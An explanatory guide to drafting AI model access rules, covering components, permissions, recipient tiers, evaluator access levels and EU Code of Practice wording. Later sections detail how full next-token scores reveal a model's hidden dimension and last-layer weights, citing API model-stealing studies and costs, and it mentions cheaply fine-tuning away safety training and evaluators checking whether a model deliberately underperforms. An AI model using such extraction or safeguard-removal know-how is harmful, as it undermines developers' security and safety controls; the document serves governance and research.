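# How to define access levels and recipient categories for controlled access to AI models

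## What an access rule has to define

AI developers rarely give everyone the same access to a model. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) gives the example of a company that offers the public a chat window, trusted researchers an interface for training the model further, and a government safety institute the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). An access rule is the text in which a developer or a government states who may use which parts of a model and what they may do with them. Someone later has to decide whether a particular laboratory, student or firm fits the rule's wording, usually without the drafter there to explain it.

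### The model and the system around it

An access rule first has to define "model". For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent line between an AI model and an AI system. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and the architecture that determines how a computer applies them. A system would be one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act contains much the same distinction, since it requires a model to have further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system.

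Parameters are numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one node of a neural network affects another, and people commonly call all the parameters "weights". Weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

When a language model runs, software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network passes them through its layers and computes intermediate values, the activations, which exist only while it processes that input. At the end it produces one score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities p:

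p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a model has a vocabulary of just three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Someone who sees all the log-probabilities therefore learns the differences between the logits but not the logits themselves, so a careful rule lists logits and log-probabilities separately. After calculating the probabilities, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting text is the output.

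Commercial interfaces differ in how many of the top next-token scores they return, and in whether those scores are logits or log-probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method for finding out what further training has taught a model by comparing its next-token scores with those of the original. The method needs only the ranking of tokens, so it works with either kind of score, but it can run into difficulty when an interface returns just the top five. A rule that grants "log-probabilities" without saying how many may therefore not give users enough to apply the method.

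Three more terms complete the basic vocabulary. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data. It changes the weights or adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter, which Sun and colleagues count as part of the model. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's input, for instance to set the assistant's role and limits. Sun and colleagues don't count it as part of the model, because it contains no trained parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard in its glossary as a protective measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm.

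Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard is part of the model's weights. They also add classifiers and monitoring, which are part of the system around the model. The difference matters for access because a person who receives only the weights does not get the classifiers or monitoring and can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

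Developers' documents don't always clearly separate a model from the system built around it. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers the product's safety filtering, which is not part of the model itself. "Access to the model" may therefore mean access with or without the filters, and an evaluator studying the worst the model can do needs to know which.

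### Why "open or closed" was too coarse

Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled interaction while the developer limits how they can use, modify and reproduce it (Shevlane, 2022, *Structured Access*). The model usually stays on the developer's servers. Shevlane described this approach and gave it the name still used today. Developers had long seen only two options, which were to publish a model for anyone to download or to keep it private. Publication lets outsiders study and build on the model, but the developer can no longer see or stop harmful uses. If the model is kept private, outsiders can't check whether it is safe.

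The idea rests on software being both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy a file of weights, and they can also run it on the right computer. Shevlane compares controlled access to a keycard that lets the holder use certain rooms of a building without seeing the building's plans. Two kinds of control follow from this. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the software, as with a model that never learned a dangerous skill, or be part of the procedure, as when a developer vets applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them.

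OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of controlled access. Approved users reached it through a web page or a programming interface (API), and OpenAI sorted applications into three groups: generally safe, forbidden, and judged case by case.

Shevlane contrasts this with releasing some pieces of a model and holding back others. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive replies, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the whole model, and the rest could do nothing with it. No level of disclosure limited people to harmless uses. Information also spreads easily, and nobody can take it back. Shevlane adds in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog post on the same work, that the harm a technology does often becomes clear only once it is too late to reverse, whereas a developer who hosts a model can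 still withdraw it or narrow its scope.

Critics object that controlled access concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answers that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead. The strength of this answer depends on how well the terms are defined, because a developer that restricts a model to "trusted" users without defining the word keeps the discretion that the critics fear.

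Meanwhile, work on model release had also challenged the binary between open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable access and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and argues that the risks and benefits depend on which combination of components a developer publishes. Bengio and colleagues apply "open-weight" to any model whose weights the public can download, and note that people still disagree about what else a developer must publish before a model counts as open source.

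A gradient improves on the binary, but it puts everything on one line, with no obvious place for a researcher who may read the training data but not access the weights. Releasing a component also doesn't determine who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors needed to run Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, excluding servers. The binary persists despite these criticisms. Toh and Jain still complain in 2026 that the debate conflates how capable a system may become with who may obtain it.

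### Component, permission, recipient

The position paper *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, December 2024) also doubts that access can be described on a single spectrum, because a spectrum suggests that each step towards openness adds usefulness at a steady rate. It adds that a user may extract information about one part of a model through another. The paper instead divides the decision differently, into three elements.

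An access rule has to define a component, a permission and a recipient. A component, which the paper calls a "model aspect", is any part of a model, or information about it, that a developer can share or withhold, such as weights, code, training data or outputs. A permission, or "access style", is what someone may do with a component, such as sample outputs, inspect, fine-tune or modify. Not every component supports every permission, and the paper treats existing lists of permissions as provisional because new models may allow new permissions. A recipient, or "access group", is who gets access: a company's own staff, governments, outside auditors, research communities or the general public.

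An access level is a named set of permissions over components, with conditions and a duration. A recipient category is a defined class of people or organisations to which a developer offers an access level. The definition of an access level includes duration because the length of access affects how useful it is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

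A rule with all three elements might let a university laboratory with a signed agreement query a model, read the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and use the results for safety research but not to train another model.

A rule that grants "grey-box access" instead of naming log-probabilities leaves unclear what the developer must provide. The label means access between black-box, where a person sees only outputs, and white-box, where a person can fully see or change the internals. Charnock and colleagues use it for limited access to internals, such as activations or log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), written for incident investigators, uses it for logs, system prompts and records of tool use, and expressly excludes the model's internals. A developer could provide either set and claim to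 have followed the rule. The other labels are no more precise. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that people sometimes call access to logits white-box, although such access reveals no parameters.

Even if an access rule names the component precisely, saying only that a laboratory "has access to" the log-probabilities does not stop the laboratory from collecting millions of them and training its own model on them, which is a form of distillation. If the rule describes the recipients only as "researchers", staff at a rival company qualify, while the developer can still turn away an academic whose findings it dislikes by deciding that this person is not a researcher.

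Official texts have the same weakness. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues found that the code explains the word only by reference to best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. They propose three access levels that they believe correspond to those phrases, but the code itself does not include these levels.

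### The 2024 request for precise definitions

In November 2024, Kembery and Reed called for the companies that build the most capable models to publish "Responsible Access Policies". These would set out procedures for deciding which users get which kind of access, with an assessment matrix that plots users against kinds of access. Kembery and Reed write that the policies need definitions precise enough to avoid unfairness, prevent confusion and close legal loopholes.

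They give no examples of the three dangers, but examples are easy to find. A category limited to accredited universities excludes a competent researcher who has no post at one. The term "grey-box" causes the kind of confusion just described. And if "research organisation" means any body that does research, a company barred from a model can set up a research subsidiary and apply again.

Whoever defines the kinds of access has to check how much a person can learn about one part of a model by using another. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and details of its architecture, which the developer may have meant to keep secret. The rule also has to define "research organisations", "trusted third-parties" and "public" so that a company can follow its own decisions and others can evaluate them. As a practical test, Kembery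 and Reed add that outside watchdogs should get a clear signal when a company breaks its procedure.

Their example of the gap was the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which they date to 2023. It provided for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as one. Company programmes for trusted users have developed since then, but the example shows how a safety measure can depend wholly on a term that nobody has defined.

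Both 2024 papers are arguments rather than studies. Neither supplies the definitions it calls for or documents harm caused by loose wording, and Kembery and colleagues say that evidence on the effects of different kinds of access is scarce. The case for precision holds without evidence of harm, because no one can check compliance with a term that has no criteria. How precise a rule should be is harder to say, because one tied closely to today's interfaces will soon be out of date. Drawing on the literature on legal drafting, Sun and colleagues suggest that the main text should let a non-specialist decide from the words alone whether something falls inside it, with each element tied to a feature that people can observe or document. They would put finer classifications in secondary documents, which are easier to revise.

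A drafter can sensibly start by listing everything a recipient will be able to see and do, because nobody can judge whether a recipient is suitable without knowing what that recipient would get. The next step is to test whether any listed component reveals a withheld one, and whether the levels stay separate once recipients copy or pool outputs. It makes sense to define the recipients only after these tests, starting with research organisations and independent evaluators, then users whom a developer trusts on grounds of identity, purpose and security, and then the public. At this stage the drafter also defines what counts as release and who counts as a foreign recipient. The drafter can then assign recipients to levels, search the combined text for loopholes, and check whom the finished rule excludes without good reason.

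## Listing what a recipient can see and do

### From release levels to researchers' needs

Solaiman's release gradient ranks models by how widely their developers release them. Two models at the same point on the gradient can still offer very different access, because one API may return only text while another returns log-probabilities and lets customers fine-tune. Anyone defining access levels therefore needs to list the specific permissions each level grants.

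*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists 19 forms of access in five groups, based on the needs of safety researchers. Sampling means sending prompts and receiving output, sometimes with next-token scores or a choice of the method that picks each token. Three other groups cover fine-tuning a model, inspecting its internals and modifying them. The "meta" group covers information and supporting material, such as training data, snapshots of the model from different stages of training, and families of related models that differ in size or amount of fine-tuning.

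Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023 to see which forms of access mattered. They started with papers from five AI laboratories and added papers that cited them. They recorded what access each paper used and then interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by industry researchers, 26 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open-source models and five used an API.

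The access researchers needed varied sharply by field. Nearly every paper involved sampling from a model, and almost three quarters of those on alignment, which aims to make models behave as users want, also involved fine-tuning one. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, were the most likely to inspect and modify internals. Sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, though the interviewees thought evaluators should do more than observe a model's behaviour.

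Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on. Eight complained of missing information about models. One explained that without the training data, a researcher who sees worrying behaviour can't tell whether the model copied it from the data or developed it another way. The counts of papers probably understate demand for deep access, because they reflect what researchers did with the access they had. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with logits, fine-tuning, model families, better information, and stable versions that would let a study continue after a newer model came out.

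### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues wrote their list for the narrower case of outside evaluators testing models for dangerous capabilities. They surveyed existing standards, research on open-weight models and companies' published evaluation reports, and separated three dimensions that earlier lists had mixed together.

Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model. It ranges from no access before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. Model information is what the developer tells the evaluator about the training data, the configuration of the deployed product, the developer's internal evaluations, and safeguards. Each of these four kinds of information has a minimal, a substantial and a comprehensive grade. For internal evaluations, the minimal grade is an assertion about the results, such as OpenAI's statement to METR,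 a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The substantial grade adds a description of the methods, and the comprehensive grade includes the full reports and transcripts. The time frame is how long the evaluator has.

Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, from these dimensions. Several entries use technical terms. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A helpful-only version has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Gradients show how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the loss function, which is a chosen measure of error. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent, for instance by running its commands and returning the results to it.

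| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, switching classifiers on and off | Fine-tuning on any data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Viewing and changing activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to classifiers |
| Training data | Topics excluded, dual-use topics included, model specification, areas covered in fine-tuning | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets, how the developer selected the data |
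| Deployment | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections, sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design of filters, performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules on staff access |
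| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability. They suggest AL3 for a step change in capability, or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They think companies could offer AL2 now, because legal and technical safeguards can contain the remaining risk.

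The short names of the levels don't match their contents well. AL2 is called "grey-box", but its list leaves out logits and activations, which are part of the paper's definition of grey-box access. Only AL3 adds them. AL1 is labelled "minimal information", but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which count as substantial information on the paper's scale. The time limits also overlap, since an evaluator with 25 business days meets the requirement for all three levels. A contract can avoid these problems by copying out the list instead of using a label such as "grey-box access with substantial information".

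### The EU's "appropriate" access

Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three phrases in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They call AL1 "best practice" because developers commonly let outsiders query a model before release. They call AL2 "the state of the art" because companies have sometimes offered fine-tuning, control over sampling, and log-probabilities. They call AL3 "more innovative" because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

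The glossary in the Code of Practice ranks the phrases in the same order, with the state of the art beyond best practice and more innovative methods beyond the state of the art. The Code doesn't specify which of the three a company has to reach. Any of them can count as "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. On that reading, AL2 would often be the minimum, whereas Charnock and colleagues set the minimum at AL1. They warn, however, that best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

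The Code's provision on evaluators also leaves unclear when companies must provide gradients. Companies must give evaluators "adequate" access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. According to the glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so an evaluator could argue that gradients are required whenever a test needs them. The company could argue that "as appropriate" gives it a choice, and could cite the AL scale, which puts gradients beyond the state of the art.

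The access required by a phrase like "state of the art" also changes without anyone amending the rule. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days or had disclosed training data beyond AL1. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One is Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and see relevant training data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals. Access that counted as experimental in January was part of signed agreements ten months later. A developer that had promised "state-of-the-art access" would now have to provide more than when it made the promise, or at least argue over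 whether it must.

Time is the only part of the standard with a number. The Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, roughly a quarter of that period. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try obvious attacks, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version tested differs from the one released.

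Some evaluators get no time with a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Charnock and colleagues include "no external access before deployment" in their taxonomy, but the AL scale has no level for it. A rule that uses the scale should add one, so that developers who gave an evaluator no access before release have a level to report.

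### The same labels with different contents

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce on secure access for outside evaluators. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and on contact with 39 experts. The project, which Google supported, covers only closed models and excludes access by regulators.

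Hurel and colleagues use the labels AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, and sort access into seven types: queries and their results, reading internals, writing to internals, configuration, training and evaluation data, scaffolding, and computing infrastructure. In a table, they assign the components of each type to levels, and they put several components at a different level than Charnock and colleagues did.

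| Component | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt | AL1 | AL2 |
| Helpful-only version | AL1 | Not listed |
| Logits | AL3 | AL2 |
| Activations | AL3 | AL2 for a selection, AL3 for all |
| Training data | AL3, as a breakdown of contents | AL3, as the data itself |
| Weights | Not listed | AL3 |

A contract might grant an evaluator "AL1 access" without saying whose definition of AL1 applies. The evaluator might then expect the raw chain of thought, while the developer supplies only final answers. If the model fails a hacking task, the evaluator could have used its reasoning to judge whether it lacked the skill, refused, or deliberately did badly, but the answer alone may not show which. The mismatch would also matter for security if a law reserved AL2 for vetted recipients. An unvetted recipient could read all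 of the raw reasoning under the older definition, but none of it under the RUSI table.

Charnock and colleagues treat the system prompt as minimal information because it helps an evaluator tell whether the model can't answer a dangerous question or is following an instruction not to. An operator can delete such an instruction in minutes, so a refusal that depends on one should be less reassuring. However, an evaluator with AL1 access in RUSI's sense may not see the prompt. If a statute adopted RUSI's table and required security clearance for everyone at AL2, a recipient would need clearance to read a system prompt, even one that the developer had already published.

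The mismatch could do the most damage when it concerns weights, because nobody can take back a copied file. Charnock and colleagues give AL3 users full access to activations, gradients and logits but never list the weights, and they point out that an API can support white-box methods while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues clearly include the weights in AL3. An evaluator with a contract for "AL3 access" could therefore demand the file, and the developer could reply that an interface is enough. A law that obliged developers to give a public body AL3 access could be read as requiring them to hand over the weights, their most valuable asset. Even under RUSI's wording, it is unclear whether full access to the weights includes keeping a copy.

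In a third set of definitions, from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), white-box access covers activations, weights and architecture, while source code, training data and internal evaluation results form a separate "outside-the-box" category. An auditor promised white-box access under these definitions would get the weights but not the training data, whereas RUSI's AL3 includes both.

Hurel and colleagues want developers, evaluators and policymakers to agree on common terms, and they accept that another scheme may replace the AL scale. Their table suggests that agreeing on labels is easier than agreeing on what each label covers. Until people agree on both, a contract should either attach the full list of what the recipient can see and do or cite a dated version of one table.

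### Why a single ladder fails

Better agreement on contents would still leave the levels in one line, and access doesn't vary along one line.

Reading and writing are separate permissions. A user can fine-tune a model through an API without seeing its weights. Bucknall and Trager give the example of ablation, where a researcher sets part of a network to zero and watches how the behaviour changes, without needing to know the original values. Other researchers need to read activations but not change anything. RUSI's table helpfully lists reading and writing in separate rows, but it assigns both to the same three levels. A laboratory that needs selected activations has to apply for AL2, which also includes fine-tuning. RUSI's taskforce rates write access as the riskiest kind, so the laboratory would have to justify a risky permission that it doesn't want.

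Depth and duration also vary separately. An evaluator may have access to gradients for three days or to a chat window for a year. Charnock and colleagues say that one dimension can partly make up for another. With log-probabilities, for example, an evaluator needs fewer samples for a reliable estimate, which helps when time is short. But they say one dimension can't replace another, since some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outputs even with the full dataset. They think companies need not offer the same grade on every dimension. Their taxonomy has three grades of model access before release and three grades for each of four kinds of information. This makes 3^5 = 243 combinations without counting duration, and the AL scale has names for three of them.

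When safeguards are weakened, a recipient at a lower access level can obtain more dangerous output than one at a higher level. An AL1 user, as Charnock and colleagues define it, can query a helpful-only version with the classifiers switched off. This user sees no internals but can obtain instructions that the public product would refuse to give. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that a malicious evaluator might use such a version for help with a cyberattack. A researcher who reads the activations of a fully safeguarded model sees far more of the model's workings, but the text they get is no more dangerous than what an ordinary customer gets. A rule that checks recipients more strictly at each level would therefore check this researcher more strictly than the AL1 user.

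The Code of Practice handles this better than the AL scale. Once a model is on the market, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Companies may set different selection criteria and security measures for each, so an evaluator can qualify for the chain of thought without qualifying for the version with the fewest mitigations.

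Recent agreements don't fit the ladder either. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR can see much more of the company than an AL3 evaluator who works through an API, but it can't see the architecture, some of which RUSI's table grants at AL2. The term "employee-level access" doesn't solve the problem, because it defines one group's permissions by another's, so METR's access could change if Anthropic changes what its risk teams can open.

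ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. These jobs require different kinds of records rather than different amounts of the same records.

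### A template for one level

A drafter can avoid the ladder by writing each level as a set of entries, one for each component or group of components with the same terms. Seven fields in each entry cover the differences described so far.

The component field should identify the exact model version, and the permission field should treat copying as separate from reading.

Precision is how much detail the recipient gets. An entry might specify whether the recipient sees the raw chain of thought or a summary, the log-probabilities of five tokens or of all of them, and samples from a dataset or only percentages.

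Volume is the number of queries, training runs or hours of computing a recipient can use. A low limit can make otherwise generous access nearly useless. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An evaluator with 100 attempts has a 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, chance of never seeing it succeed. With 500 attempts, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Cost also limits volume. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that API experiments get expensive when a researcher wants statistically significant results.

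The place field records where the recipient works with the model and by what means. The Code of Practice allows access through an API, on premises, on developer-provided hardware, or by public download of the parameters. Place determines whether a recipient who can read the weights can also keep them, since someone who reads a file on a personal machine can save it.

The list should give the start and end dates of access and state whether that period falls before the model's release. It should also state that the same version will stay available throughout, because a change of version could force the evaluator to start again partway through.

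The field for safeguards in force records separately whether refusal training, classifiers and monitoring are on or off. An evaluator might test a helpful-only model with no classifiers while the developer still logs every query. Logging protects against misuse but also shows the developer what the evaluator is testing. In formal external evaluations, the Code prohibits companies from undermining a test's integrity by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission.

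The template should also say whether its list is complete. Under the Code's definition of "including", a list is a minimum and the recipient may be entitled to more. For an access level, it is safer to withhold anything the list doesn't mention, so that a developer launching a new feature doesn't accidentally grant it to every existing recipient.

Apollo's work at OpenAI can serve as an example because its announced terms include a duration. The entry below covers the models and checkpoints. The last column marks which details thezvi quotes from the announcements and which are invented here to show how exact an entry should be.

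| Field | Entry for Apollo's team of six | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One public model and one unreleased model, each with ten training checkpoints, all identified by version number | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints are announced; the numbers are invented |
| Permission | Query the models; read outputs, chain of thought and log-probabilities; no fine-tuning and no copying of weights | Independent testing is announced; the detail is invented |
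| Precision | Raw chain of thought; log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step | Invented |
| Volume | Two million queries in total, with more on written request | Necessary computing is announced; the figure is invented |
| Place | OpenAI's offices, on OpenAI's hardware | Work within OpenAI is announced; the hardware rule is invented |
| Duration | Four months from a stated date, with every listed version available throughout | Four months is announced; the rest is invented |
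| Safeguards in force | Refusal training as in each listed version; classifiers off; security logging on, with no analysis of test content without Apollo's permission | Invented |

Apollo also receives training data, evaluation results, records of interventions during training, and flagged behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring systems. Each needs its own entry. OpenAI promises "relevant" training data, for instance, so the precision field for that entry should record who decides what is relevant and whether Apollo can search the rest of the data to check.

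Apollo's access also includes conversations with OpenAI's researchers, where permission to know something differs from permission to publish it. Apollo can publish information that rests on these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

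Anthropic ties publication rights to its access levels. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR's tier has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Access and publication rights should be decided separately, because an evaluator on a narrow assignment may need little information and still need to publish freely. In a template, the right to publish belongs in each entry's permission field, where the developer can grant it without granting deeper access.

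## Testing whether one part of a model reveals another

Writing one entry per component lets a developer grant some parts of a model and withhold others. This works only if recipients can't infer the withheld parts from the ones they get. Cross-component inference means learning about a withheld component from an available one. It is often possible to some extent, and how much a recipient can learn depends on the pair of components. For example, a recipient can use next-token scores for the whole vocabulary to find the width of a model's last layer, but nobody has used them to recover the layers underneath.

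### Why next-token scores reveal the last layer

Just before a language model produces its logits, it holds a list of h numbers called the hidden state, which is one of its activations. The model multiplies this list by a matrix W, the weights of its last layer, to get V logits, one for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W g

Here g is the hidden state, z is the list of logits, and W has V rows and h columns. V is usually much larger than h.

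Suppose a toy model has hidden dimension h = 2 and vocabulary size V = 4, and turns the hidden state (a, b) into the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). Someone who sees only the logits will soon notice that the third always equals the sum of the first two, and the fourth equals twice the first minus the second. Only two of the four numbers vary independently, so they can infer that the hidden state uses two dimensions.

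The same reasoning works at any size. Each logit vector is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so all logit vectors lie in a space of at most h dimensions, however large V is. If Z is a matrix of n logit vectors side by side, and H holds the matching hidden states, then

Z = W H, and therefore rank(Z) ≤ h

The rank is the number of independent vectors, meaning those that can't be produced by combining the others. It rises as an observer collects more vectors and stops at h, provided W and H both have rank h. In practice, rounding errors obscure the rank, so researchers compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop.

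The vectors also reveal W, though not completely. Take any invertible h-by-h matrix G. A model with the last layer W G and the hidden states G⁻¹ g would produce

(W G)(G⁻¹ g) = W g

which is the same logits for every input. An observer can't tell the two models apart from their logits, and so recovers W only up to an unknown G. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving a would change nothing in the output.

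Commercial interfaces usually return log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a number that is the same for every token. Subtracting the average from each vector of log-probabilities gives the logits with their average removed. These vectors still lie in a space of at most h dimensions, so an observer with log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary can find h too.

With V = 100,000 and h = 4,096, W has 409.6 million entries and the unknown G has 4,096², or about 16.8 million. W is then about 0.6 per cent of a model with 70 billion parameters. Its share is larger in models with a wider last layer. Llama 3 70B has a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256, so its W has about 1.05 billion entries, or 1.5 per cent of the model.

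### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
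| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered W itself only for ada and babbage. After they aligned their copies with the real matrices, the typical error was below 0.001. They then deleted the data.

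The method measures how many dimensions a model uses, which may differ from the number in its specification. For the open model GPT-2 Small, which is specified as having 768 dimensions, it returned 757. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model's final hidden states, which effectively vary in only 757 dimensions.

Around the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta applied the same idea to a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). They collected nearly 6,000 output vectors and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. This measurement only sets an upper limit on the hidden dimension, but they concluded that it was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only inflate the count. They also guessed that the model had about 7 billion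 active parameters, since most known transformers of that width have about that many. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could be much larger overall.

Evaluators can use the same leak. Each model's outputs lie in a distinct space, so a full set of next-token scores can identify the model. Finlayson and colleagues used this to distinguish one checkpoint of a small open model from the checkpoints just before and after it. If an API's scores change but their space stays the same, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model without touching the last layer. If the space changes too, the last layer has changed. An evaluator who was promised one fixed version could use this method to check that promise, but not if the developer withheld log-probabilities to keep the model's size secret.

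Both teams used two features of the interface. One returned log-probabilities for a few top tokens, and the other, logit bias, let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together these exposed the scores of the whole vocabulary. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested forbidding queries that used both features, because combining them made the attack ten times cheaper. A drafter who assesses each permission separately would miss this kind of leak.

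The interfaces have kept changing. In October 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. By April 2026, *What do your logits know?* (2026) listed Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models as returning scores for the top 20 tokens. The prices and model names from 2024 are therefore out of date, but the algebra applies to any model that maps a small hidden state to a large vocabulary through one matrix.

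### How much further the last layer gives way

Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper examines how far an observer could narrow down the unknown G. Almost all current language models normalise the hidden state to a fixed length before multiplying it by W, so the possible hidden states lie on a sphere. W stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipsoid. An observer who can work out the exact ellipsoid knows W up to a rotation, which leaves much less uncertainty than an arbitrary G.

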